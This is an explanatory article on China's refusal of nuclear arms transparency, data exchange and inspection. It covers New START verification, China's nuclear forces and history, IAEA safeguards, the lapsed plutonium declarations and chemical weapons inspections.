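# China's refusal of strategic arms transparency, data exchange and inspection

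## What strategic arms transparency is and what China declines

Strategic arms are nuclear weapons and the long-range missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A state practises strategic arms transparency when it lets other states know what strategic arms it has, where it keeps them and what it plans to do with them. The United States and Russia took this furthest, in the treaties that limited their arsenals. China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states, along with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never declared how many nuclear weapons it has, exchanged data on its strategic forces with the United States, or opened those forces to foreign inspectors.

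The refusal has mattered more as China's arsenal has grown. Since 2019 the United States has proposed trilateral nuclear arms control talks with China and Russia, and China has turned them down. When the three presidents met at Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), called the language of that agreement modest and non-committal. China's record also matters for any agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit artificial intelligence, because each government would want evidence that the other was complying.

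### Four kinds of openness

The word "transparency" covers at least four practices, and a government can offer a lot of one while refusing another. A hypothetical base with ten missiles illustrates how much the other side learns from each practice.

The owner of the base may say when it would fire the missiles, at whom, and how large a force it thinks it needs. This is usually called declaratory transparency, which means openness about policy and intentions without numbers or locations that others can check. Other governments then know what the missiles are supposed to be for, but not that there are ten of them, and they cannot test the promise short of a war. China has long said that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that its security requires. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, point out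 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has never defined how large that minimum is. The wording is therefore consistent with both a small arsenal and a much larger one.

Giving notice of an event is different. The most common form is launch notification, in which one state warns another that it is about to launch a missile or space rocket. In September 2024 China told the United States, Russia, France and some other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Such a warning benefits both sides immediately because it keeps a test from looking like an attack. But it covers only one launch, and the recipient learns nothing about the other nine missiles at the imaginary base.

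In a data exchange, states regularly send each other declarations of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. One declaration might list ten missiles at a base with a total of fourteen warheads, and the next, six months later, ten missiles with twelve. The recipient can use the first declaration as a baseline and track changes from it. But because the owner compiles the figures, the recipient cannot tell from the declarations alone whether they are true.

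On-site inspection provides some of that assurance. Foreign or international inspectors visit the base to check a declaration or investigate a suspicion, and they count the warheads on one missile. Their count does not depend on the owner's word, but it holds only for that missile at that moment, and it would be worth little without a declared figure to compare it with.

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. Some of the evidence comes from declarations and inspections. The rest comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence that it can use without another state's permission. Satellite images can show a missile silo or a submarine at its pier, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

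### New START: the full practice

New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and that expired in February 2026, combined data exchange, notification and inspection. It set each side three limits:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not.

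The parties counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the total of 1,550 partly reflected a counting rule.

Twice a year each government sent the other its figures. The US State Department's 2012 briefing slides, *The New START Treaty*, give the totals for March of that year. The United States had declared 812 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,737 warheads, and Russia 494 with 1,492. Moscow knew from Washington's declaration that the Americans still had 187 warheads to remove before the limits took effect in 2018. The totals rested on what the Congressional Research Service, in *The New START Treaty*, describes as an extensive database of numbers, types and locations. Between the half-yearly updates, the two sides kept it current with 43 types of notification, covering weapons movements, flight tests and new models,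 among other things. They had exchanged more than 2,200 notifications by the time of the slides. Every missile and bomber also carried its own identifier, so that the other side could recognise the same missile at another site.

Each party could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the host first declared how many re-entry vehicles (the cones that each hold a warhead) were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. Because the host didn't know in advance which missile they would choose, a false figure for any of them could have been caught.

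If a host had understated the number of warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors who picked ten missiles at random in a year would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false entry. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) counts deterrence among the benefits of inspection, because a government that fears exposure has a reason not to file false figures. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as the Arms Control Association explains in *New START at a Glance*, as long as inspectors could still count them. Rules that let a host protect its secrets while still showing that it complies are called managed access.

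The value of data exchange and inspections became clearer when Russia stopped taking part. It refused inspections from 2022 and stopped sending data in February 2023, so the United States had to judge Russian compliance mainly by national technical means. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year or had exceeded that number slightly. The department acknowledged that data and inspections would not have removed all doubt. Even this assessment drew on more than a decade of Russian declarations, and China has never provided a comparable baseline.

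Even when fully implemented, New START limited only deployed warheads, not those in storage. Outlook India (2026), citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives total inventories of 5,420 warheads for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, each more than three times the treaty's limit on deployed warheads.

### China's nuclear forces

China can deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. The land-based missiles are the oldest part of the present force and by far the largest. The Rocket Force, a separate service of the People's Liberation Army, operates them, keeping some in silos and moving others on heavy trucks. The intercontinental types can reach the United States. The DF-26, with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can reach all of India and the American bases on Guam, and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. New START covered land-based missiles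 only if they were intercontinental, so a treaty modelled on it would leave out the DF-26.

At sea, China has six Type 094 submarines, each with twelve missile tubes, that operate mainly from a base on the southern island of Hainan. The air force has the smallest share. Its nuclear bomber, the H-6N, carries a large ballistic missile under its body and can refuel in flight. Only one air force unit, in Henan province, has a publicly known nuclear mission. Kristensen and colleagues, who are outside observers, estimate the whole stockpile at about 620 warheads, but no Chinese figure exists to check this against.

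The Central Military Commission, which heads China's armed forces, commands its nuclear forces. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), these forces are kept at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. The commission orders a higher level when the country comes under nuclear threat, and the forces strike back if an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons. In peacetime China appears to store nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, at regional sites and a central one under the Qinling mountains. Kristensen and colleagues, in their table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), estimate with considerable uncertainty that perhaps 34 warheads were on launchers in January 2026. If New START's methods were extended to China, inspectors counting warheads on deployed missiles would therefore find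 very few and learn almost nothing about the hundreds in storage.

China's best-known statement about nuclear weapons is its no-first-use pledge, a promise never to be the first to use them at any time or under any circumstances. It also promises unconditionally not to use them, or threaten to, against states that have none. Foreign analysts differ on how far to rely on the no-first-use pledge. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional ones, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues report both points but see little evidence that the government has departed from the policy. A count of warheads would not settle how reliable the pledge is, because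 the same missile can be used for a first strike or for retaliation.

Under the pledge, China would fire only after an attack, so enough of its weapons must survive that attack to strike back. China seeks this survivability with mobile launchers, tunnels, submarines and better early warning. The most obvious military objection to data exchange and inspection is that disclosing where the weapons are would help an attacker target them. The objection is stronger for a truck-mounted launcher in a mountain tunnel than for a silo, because researchers have already located about 320 new silos in northern China on commercial satellite photographs. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged that these silos exist.

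### What China declines

China will not state how many warheads, missiles or launchers it has, in public or in confidence to the United States. It does not take part in any regular exchange of data on their locations, and it does not allow foreign inspectors into its missile bases, submarine bases or warhead stores. It also refuses, "at this stage", to negotiate limits together with the United States and Russia, arguing that its forces are far smaller than theirs. Advance notice of launches is a partial exception. China has had a binding notification agreement with Russia since 2009, but it notifies the United States only when it chooses to.

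China offers statements of purpose instead of numbers. In the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office holds that each state should decide voluntarily how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies is of most practical use under present conditions. It also calls the no-first-use commitment a transparency measure. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed land-, sea- and air-launched missiles together for the first time. Foreign analysts could learn from this which types China has, but not how many. In March 2026 China took ambassadors and other representatives of nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing, a plant it had abandoned when construction was 85 per cent complete. The visit was not an inspection in the sense used here, because the guests had no declaration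 to check and no weapons to count.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepts that effective verification makes compliance with disarmament treaties more credible, and it wants the two largest nuclear powers to cut their arsenals in a verifiable and legally binding way. But it holds that verification measures should belong to a specific treaty, and China has joined no treaty that limits its strategic arms. The ministry says all nuclear-weapon states should enter multilateral disarmament negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but doesn't say how small the American and Russian arsenals would have to be.

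Most nuclear-armed states, including China, have never published the size of their arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues have more confidence in their estimates for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but less than in those for the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, the states China's critics usually compare it with.

Outside its nuclear forces, China has often accepted inspections. It has submitted 30 civil nuclear facilities for safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It has also accepted troop data exchange and inspections along its border with Russia and Central Asia.

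## 1963–1992: a small nuclear force and the origins of secrecy

China kept its nuclear programme secret for years before it had a weapon. In January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States in the Taiwan Strait, Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb. The government announced neither its new research institutes nor its search for a test site, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a history based largely on declassified American documents. Even people inside the programme used code names, such as Plant 404 for the complex at Jiuquan that made the nuclear core of the first bomb. The Soviet Union helped at first, but its aid agreement with China began to collapse in June 1959, and it never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

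Secrecy of this kind was normal for a bomb programme. The United States had also built its first weapons in closed towns under a code name. China's continued secrecy after its weapons entered service is harder to explain.

### The test ban and the first test

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban left underground tests legal, so the three could keep developing their weapons, while a country that had never tested would lose the simplest way to begin. China refused to join. On 31 July it proposed instead that every country renounce nuclear weapons altogether. The proposal, published in the official weekly Peking Review (1963), included an end to their use, manufacture, testing, import and export.

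China objected mainly that the treaty protected a nuclear monopoly. The Chinese government's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called it "a big fraud" that constrained peace-loving countries while the three nuclear powers kept their weapons. American records partly support the accusation. President Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the "primary purpose" of the treaty talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. But the treaty also restrained the three powers, which all gave up testing in the atmosphere.

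China issued that statement on 16 October 1964, the day it exploded its first device at Lop Nur in the western desert. The device stood on a tower, so this was the kind of test that the Moscow treaty banned. The statement presented the bomb as a defence against American nuclear threats and a way to break the monopoly. It also contained the no-first-use pledge, in almost the same words that China uses today, and proposed a world summit whose first step would be an agreement among nuclear powers not to use their weapons. It gave no indication of how many weapons China had or intended to build.

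For some years China would not discuss anything less than complete prohibition. In June 1966 the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ruled out both the test ban and any disarmament conference, according to an Associated Press report, *Limited Test Ban*. The newspaper also disclosed that the American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use agreement in connection with the test ban treaty. It dismissed the idea as a trick to get China to sign.

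### American plans to attack, 1963–64

While China was denouncing the treaty, American officials were looking for ways to use force to stop it from building a bomb. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on Beijing, including sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by Nationalist troops from Taiwan, air strikes on nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, considered open force unrealistic, though he thought it would be more effective if Moscow took part or at least approved.

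In July 1963 Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks, to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. On 31 July, the day China proposed a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese plants with conventional weapons. The plan, which they completed in December, required many sorties, which is probably why they also suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

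In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed covert commando raids. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear installation at Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. The two governments agreed to set up a joint planning group, but what it did remains unknown.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, examined the options in a top-secret study in April 1964. He warned that the United States might not have identified all the targets, and that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He judged that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify these risks. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting the test go ahead was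 better than an unprovoked American attack, and the president agreed. They left open a strike if war broke out with China, or joint action with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador turned down another American approach.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both presidents, said in 1988 that all this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents that Burr and Richelson assembled contradict him on planning, since they show that the military prepared an attack plan and the CIA studied covert raids. They are less conclusive about intent, and neither president ordered an attack.

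The warning about unidentified targets was better founded than its author knew. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first devices had, and they mistook the Baotou plant, which processed uranium, for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, although it had produced its first weapons-grade material in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the plant that was enriching uranium for the bomb.

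Chinese secrecy contributed to these mistakes, but so did the analysts' own assumption about plutonium. Despite the secrecy, satellite photographs showed the test tower at Lop Nur in August 1964. Doubt about the targets was one argument against attacking the programme, but Moscow's refusal and the danger of a wider war mattered at least as much, so the programme's survival cannot be credited to concealment alone.

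### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later the threat came from the Soviet Union. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in the river between the two countries. Moscow then combined offers to negotiate with threats. According to CNA, an American defence research organisation, Soviet leaders deliberately hinted several times that they might use nuclear weapons, especially in a limited strike on China's nuclear facilities.

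In a reversal of the roles of 1963, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. National Review reprinted this account from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. This evidence is weaker than that for the United States, whose written attack plans survive. Davydov may have been testing American opinion before a decision, or expecting the question to reach Beijing and frighten its leaders into negotiating.

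The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that Chinese leaders believed the threats were credible once they knew of the Soviet approaches. China raised the alert level of its small nuclear force, and by October the leadership had left Beijing. The fact sheet describes this as the only time that China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. The crisis eased when border talks began that month.

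### Few missiles and many hiding places

The force that China put on alert in 1969 could reach targets in Asia, but not the continental United States. The first Chinese missile that could, the DF-5, entered service in 1981, and China had only a handful of them for the rest of the decade. The DF-5 and the older land-based missiles burned liquid fuel, which crews loaded before launch. Fueling could take an hour or more, during which a missile standing in the open was an easy target.

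China could not make up for these weaknesses with numbers, so it relied on making the missiles hard to find. It kept some of its shorter-range DF-4s in caves, and crews would have rolled them out to fuel and fire them. Other missiles could move between launch sites. The government also dispersed the industry behind the weapons. From 1964 it moved factories into the mountainous interior under the Third Front programme, partly to protect them from attack. In 1967 workers began digging the 816 plant into a mountain at Chongqing, much as Robert Johnson had predicted China would do if the United States struck. Foreign diplomats toured the plant in 2026.

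The objection that declaring missile locations helps an attacker applied most strongly to a small force like China's. An enemy who knew where ten missiles were could have aimed two warheads at each and still had thousands left. The United States, with about a thousand land-based missiles and more at sea, risked much less by disclosing its silo locations.

China was using code names and unannounced institutes before the attack plans of 1963, which suggests that the plans did not make it secretive. The experience of 1969 gave Chinese leaders a strong reason to keep hiding their weapons, but the claim that they withheld the numbers for this reason is an inference from their actions. In its 1964 statement, China explained why it built the bomb but not why it kept the details secret.

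Chinese officers have since drawn this connection themselves. *China's Nuclear Weapons and the Prospects for Multilateral Arms Control* (Klotz and Bloom, 2013) quotes Yao Yunzhu, a major general and well-known voice on Chinese nuclear policy, calling some opaqueness "an integral part of China's no-first-use policy". Her remark is good evidence of military thinking in 2013, when the idea that uncertainty about numbers deters an attacker was well established. It is weaker evidence of what Mao's government thought.

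Embarrassment may have played a part too. In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016), a collection of essays by mostly Chinese specialists, Li Bin writes that China has worried for generations that falling behind militarily would expose it to attack. Publishing a count of its nuclear weapons in the 1970s would have revealed how far behind it was.

### The condition of 1982

After China took its seat at the United Nations in 1971, its refusal to discuss partial measures gradually softened. On 11 June 1982 its foreign minister, Huang Hua, addressed a special session on disarmament. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982), he wanted Moscow and Washington first to "stop testing, improving or manufacturing nuclear weapons" and to cut every type of nuclear weapon and delivery system by 50 per cent. The other nuclear states should then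 also stop, and reduce their arsenals "according to an agreed scale and procedure". Huang said China was ready to join them if the two superpowers acted first.

*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* describes this as China's first concrete package of nuclear disarmament proposals. It was more specific than anything China had offered in the 1960s, but it did not commit China to halving its own arsenal and left the Chinese share of the reductions to a later negotiation. That negotiation would presumably have needed a Chinese starting figure, which Huang did not supply.

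He told the assembly that disarmament agreements should provide for "strict and effective international verification", with sanctions for violations, and that every state should have the right to take part in supervising them. But his condition concerned only who should disarm first and left open what China would disclose when its turn came.

The offer required little of China at the time, because Washington and Moscow were both building new weapons and neither was likely to stop improving them at China's request. *China at the UN*, a CIA assessment written before the session, predicted that Beijing would use disarmament to set itself apart from the superpowers and win support in the Third World. It also reported that Chinese officials were deeply sceptical of arms talks and feared that an American deal with Moscow could bring other changes. These motives do not prove that the offer was insincere,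 and it was never tested because the superpowers did not meet its terms.

### How the condition changed

Later in the 1980s Chinese diplomats dropped the figure of one half and called on the superpowers to reduce their stockpiles "drastically". In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the first treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces, and deeper reductions followed. China's wording changed to reflect these cuts. Its 2010 defence white paper, which Klotz and Bloom quote, called on the countries with the largest arsenals to "further drastically reduce" them, and on all nuclear-weapon states to abandon deterrence policies based on first use. By 2019–2020 China justified its refusal of three-way talks by citing the gap between its arsenal and those of the United States and Russia, without specifying a percentage by which theirs should shrink.

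The change from "half" to "drastic" matters because it removed a threshold that could be checked. At the session Huang addressed, the Philippine delegate put the superpowers' arsenals at around 50,000 warheads. The American and Russian inventories now total about 10,500, roughly a fifth of that. If China had kept its 1982 figure, the two countries would have met the numerical part of the condition long ago.

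China can reasonably reply that Huang's condition also required an end to improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and that both countries are still modernising theirs. The looser language was not entirely new, since elsewhere in the same speech Huang asked the superpowers only to have "substantially cut back their armaments" before others join. The demand for no-first-use pledges goes back to 1964. But by dropping the only number in its offer, China left itself to decide when the others had done enough.

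### Joining the NPT

China joined the NPT in March 1992, having long condemned it, like the test ban, for preserving the privileges of the powers that already had the bomb. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had tested one in October 1964, so it could join as a nuclear-weapon state, with the privileges it had criticised.

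The treaty places very different obligations on the two groups. A state without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of its nuclear material to show that it is not making weapons. China promised not to help such states acquire nuclear weapons and to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, with no deadline. The treaty did not require China to declare its warheads or admit inspectors to its missile bases.

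## Civil inspections China accepted, from 1984

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, in 1984, eight years before it joined the NPT. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China volunteered in 1985 to place civil facilities under the agency's safeguards. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays where its owner has declared it.

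China had a commercial reason to volunteer for inspections. In July 1985 President Reagan had sent Congress an agreement on nuclear trade with China, and countries that sold reactors and fuel wanted assurance that their exports would not be used in bombs. China's later safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows it to use the agency's inspections to meet conditions of this kind in its contracts with other countries.

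### How the safeguards agreement works

Other NPT members must place all their nuclear material under safeguards, but the five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer, under voluntary-offer agreements. China's agreement dates from September 1988 and took effect a year later. The official French text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), sets out the procedure.

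China sends the agency a list of peaceful nuclear facilities, and China may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. The agency chooses which listed facilities to inspect and notifies China, but it has no right to choose a plant that China has left off the list.

China must then report all the nuclear material in the facility within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agency chose it. China also describes the facility's purpose, capacity and layout, and how material moves through it. If China considers some design information too sensitive to send to Vienna, the agency's staff can examine it in China.

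The agency then checks the material much as an auditor checks stock. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 250. Its books should show 1,050 kilograms at the end. If a physical count finds 1,048, the two missing kilograms are the "inventory difference", and the agency must judge whether measurement error could explain them. The agency's formal finding for each part of a plant is this difference and the margin of error.

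Inspectors verify China's opening report and return for routine inspections. They compare the reports with the plant's records and check the location, quantity and composition of the material. They can take their own measurements, obtain samples and use surveillance equipment. If the agency thinks China's information is inadequate, it can call for a special inspection. China may object to any inspector, but if repeated objections obstruct the work, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors.

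So far this is close to what happens in a non-nuclear-weapon state. But China may also withdraw material from a chosen facility, or take the whole facility off the list, by notifying the agency, and safeguards on the material then end. The notice gives the date and the quantity and composition of the material. China does not have to give a reason or, in exceptional circumstances, advance notice.

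Because of this right, inspectors in China look for material that has left a chosen facility without the proper notice, whereas in Japan or Brazil they look for signs that the government has diverted material to weapons. If no foreign supplier had attached conditions to the material, China could notify the agency and move the material into its weapons programme without breaking the rules on withdrawal.

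### What China has offered

China had submitted nine facilities for safeguards by 2004 and has now submitted 30. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 30 include power reactors of three types (pressurised-water, heavy-water and high-temperature gas-cooled), research reactors, one uranium enrichment plant and one fuel production line. The enrichment plant is probably the Russian-supplied one at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province.

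China has offered 30 facilities for inspection, but the agency need not inspect them all. The agency pays for its own inspections, and under the agreement's preamble it should spend no more than their purpose requires. Because China may legally make nuclear weapons, inspecting every Chinese power station would do little to stop the spread of such weapons. The agency needs China's consent to publish even summary information about the safeguarded material, so the public can learn only a limited amount about the inspections.

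The ministry does identify one facility that the agency chose, the high-temperature reactor at Shidao Bay in Shandong, which entered commercial operation in December 2023. Its fuel consists of hundreds of thousands of small spheres that circulate through the core, so inspectors cannot count them as they would the long fuel assemblies of an ordinary reactor. China and the agency jointly developed a safeguards method for it. The agency could use that experience if a country without nuclear weapons bought a similar reactor, which makes inspecting Shidao Bay more useful than confirming the contents of another standard power station in China.

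The list also has gaps. China had 59 power reactors in operation at the end of 2025, so many must be missing unless some entries cover several reactors. The ministry mentions one enrichment plant, but *Countries*, a reference work by the independent nuclear experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), identifies three civil centrifuge plants. The ministry also mentions no plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, and none of the fast reactors that could produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Its description may not be exhaustive, but foreign governments worry about these civil plants most.

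### The Additional Protocol

Ordinary safeguards are based on what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement.

Articles 2 and 3 of the model extend a state's required reporting to its nuclear research, uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment. Articles 4 to 10 deal with "complementary access", the right of inspectors to go beyond the places where a state has declared nuclear material. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting, and they can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.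 Article 7 provides for managed access, and Article 15 protects confidential information.

China signed its own protocol in December 1998 and brought it into force in March 2002, the first nuclear-weapon state to do so. But the Chinese text covers much less than the model. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project of Hiroshima Prefecture, describes it as similar to Russia's and India's, with provisions on supplying information and protecting classified information but none on complementary access. The IAEA therefore gained no new right to visit places in China.

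The reporting duties mostly concern China's nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. If China reports shipping reactor equipment to another country, the agency can check whether that country has declared receiving it. The protocol helps the agency uncover secret programmes elsewhere but gives it little information about China's own.

The American protocol, in force since January 2009, adopts the model text, including complementary access, but allows the United States to exclude any activity of direct national security significance. Neither country has opened its weapons plants to such access, so the difference is in civil industry, where the agency can request access to an undeclared site in the United States but has no such right in China. China was first, as it claims, but it accepted a considerably lighter obligation than the United States did.

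### The plutonium declarations and their end

From 1997 China also took part in a small data exchange. Nine countries, including all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, but it can be used in new fuel or a weapon only after a reprocessing plant has chemically separated it. Each country promised to publish how much separated civil plutonium it held at the end of each year. The IAEA circulates these figures but does not verify them.

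China first declared a plutonium stock for the end of 2010, of 13.8 kilograms. By the end of 2016 it had 40.9 kilograms, enough for about five nuclear explosives at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms each. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) contains the last declaration. In its covering note, dated 18 September 2017, China described the figures as "in accordance with China's commitment under the Guidelines".

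China has filed no declaration since and has not explained why. Other governments have been late too. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that by March 2025 neither Britain nor the United States had filed figures for the end of 2023. By then China had missed seven years in a row. The guidelines are not a treaty, and the IAEA cannot enforce them.

The lack of declarations was conspicuous because China had been separating plutonium since 2010 at a pilot plant at Jiuquan, in Gansu province, which can process 50 tonnes of used fuel a year. About one per cent of the fuel is plutonium, so at full capacity the plant yields roughly 500 kilograms annually. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, cites a conference report that it reached that capacity in 2017, the first year for which China declared nothing. From this he estimates that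 China may have accumulated 4 to 5 tonnes, about a hundred times its last declared stock. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, puts the start of stable operation around 2019, which would lower the estimate by about a tonne. Even the lower figure would exceed IPFM's estimate of roughly 2.9 tonnes for China's military plutonium.

Much larger plants are now coming into use at Jinta, in the same province. China is building three, the first two with a capacity of 200 tonnes of fuel a year each and the third probably the same. Neither the government nor the state company that owns them has announced that any is running. Workers dissolve used fuel in nitric acid at about 90 degrees Celsius, which requires boilers, and satellite images show steam above the boiler stacks in November 2024 and more clearly in January 2026. Zhang concludes from the steam that the first plant started by mid-2025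 and perhaps in late 2024. The steam shows that the boilers were working, but not how much plutonium, if any, the plant produced. Zhang thinks the second plant could be ready or already operating, while Kobayashi expects it by the early 2030s.

China has a civil use for this plutonium. It is building two CFR-600 fast reactors on Changbiao Island in Fujian province. The first began operating in 2023 with Russian fuel, and the second may run on Chinese fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium. Zhang calculates that the second reactor would need about one tonne of plutonium a year. The first Jinta plant would separate two tonnes a year at full capacity, so the surplus would grow quickly even if the reactor ran as planned.

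Fast reactors also raise a military concern. The plutonium from an ordinary power reactor is poor weapons material, because only about half of it is plutonium-239 and the plutonium-238 in it gives off damaging heat. A fast breeder reactor can have a "blanket" of uranium around its core, and according to Kobayashi, the plutonium that forms there is more than 97 per cent plutonium-239. The Japan Times (2023) reported an American intelligence forecast that the first CFR-600 could help China increase its stock of warheads as much as fourfold in twelve years.

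How soon China could use blanket plutonium depends on whether it has a plant that can separate it. Kobayashi expects facilities for fast-reactor fuel to take considerable time, because cutting up and dissolving that fuel differs from doing the same with ordinary fuel, and the pilot plant took years to run steadily. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that China could process most of the blanket in its existing plants, because the blanket is lightly irradiated uranium, which is relatively easy to handle.

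None of this proves that the programme has a military purpose. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at the UN's disarmament research institute, told The Japan Times that it was "entirely possible" that the breeder programme was purely civilian, but the end of the plutonium reports made him nervous. Annual figures would have helped outsiders check whether the programme was civilian. If the Jinta plant separated two tonnes of plutonium in a year and the reactor used one, the declared stock ought to rise by one tonne, and a smaller rise would need explaining. China could still publish false figures, but it would have to keep them consistent with satellite images of the plants and reactors.

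Japan has asked China at NPT conferences to resume reporting, and Zhang argues that doing so would be in China's own interest. The reporting consisted of only one figure a year about civil material, and China stopped it without giving a reason, which is discouraging for anyone considering a data exchange on weapons.

### Chemical weapons: inspections China cannot decline

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member and requires each to declare relevant chemical plants, including commercial ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, chooses which declared plants to inspect. These inspections are less voluntary for China than nuclear ones because it cannot remove a chemical plant from inspection by sending a notice, though it can remove a nuclear plant that way under its safeguards agreement.

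China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The total averages about 25 a year, compared with the 18 that New START allowed each side. China's State Council Information Office claims that China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member.

The size of China's chemical industry explains much of that record. A country with more declared plants will usually receive more inspectors, regardless of its government's attitude toward them. The OPCW also inspects most plants infrequently. China's report on its implementation of the convention in 2016, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, lists 241 industrial inspections worldwide that year among 5,220 declared facilities, or about one in twenty. Still, hundreds of visits over more than two decades have given Chinese officials and companies practice in preparing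 declarations and receiving foreign inspectors.

China also gains from the convention, which requires Japan to pay for destroying the large quantities of chemical weapons its troops left on Chinese territory in 1945. Inspections of this work put pressure on Japan as well as on China. *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, a chapter on China's declarations for 2016, lists storage sites at Harbaling, Shijiazhuang and elsewhere whose contents China reports to the OPCW. Japan has missed four deadlines for finishing the destruction, and Beijing wants the OPCW to strengthen its verification.

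The convention's strongest provision is the challenge inspection. A member that suspects a violation can request an inspection of any location in another member state, declared or undeclared, civilian or military. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors may arrive in the country as little as 12 hours after the host learns of the request. The host must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and give them access within 108 hours.

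Managed access limits what inspectors can see once inside. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let the inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy their concerns in another way.

By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, China accepted that foreign inspectors could demand entry to a missile base, but only to investigate suspected chemical weapons, and China could cover the missiles. No government requested such a challenge inspection in any country during the convention's first 25 years, so how China would respond to one remains unknown. The inspections China has received were at sites it declared.

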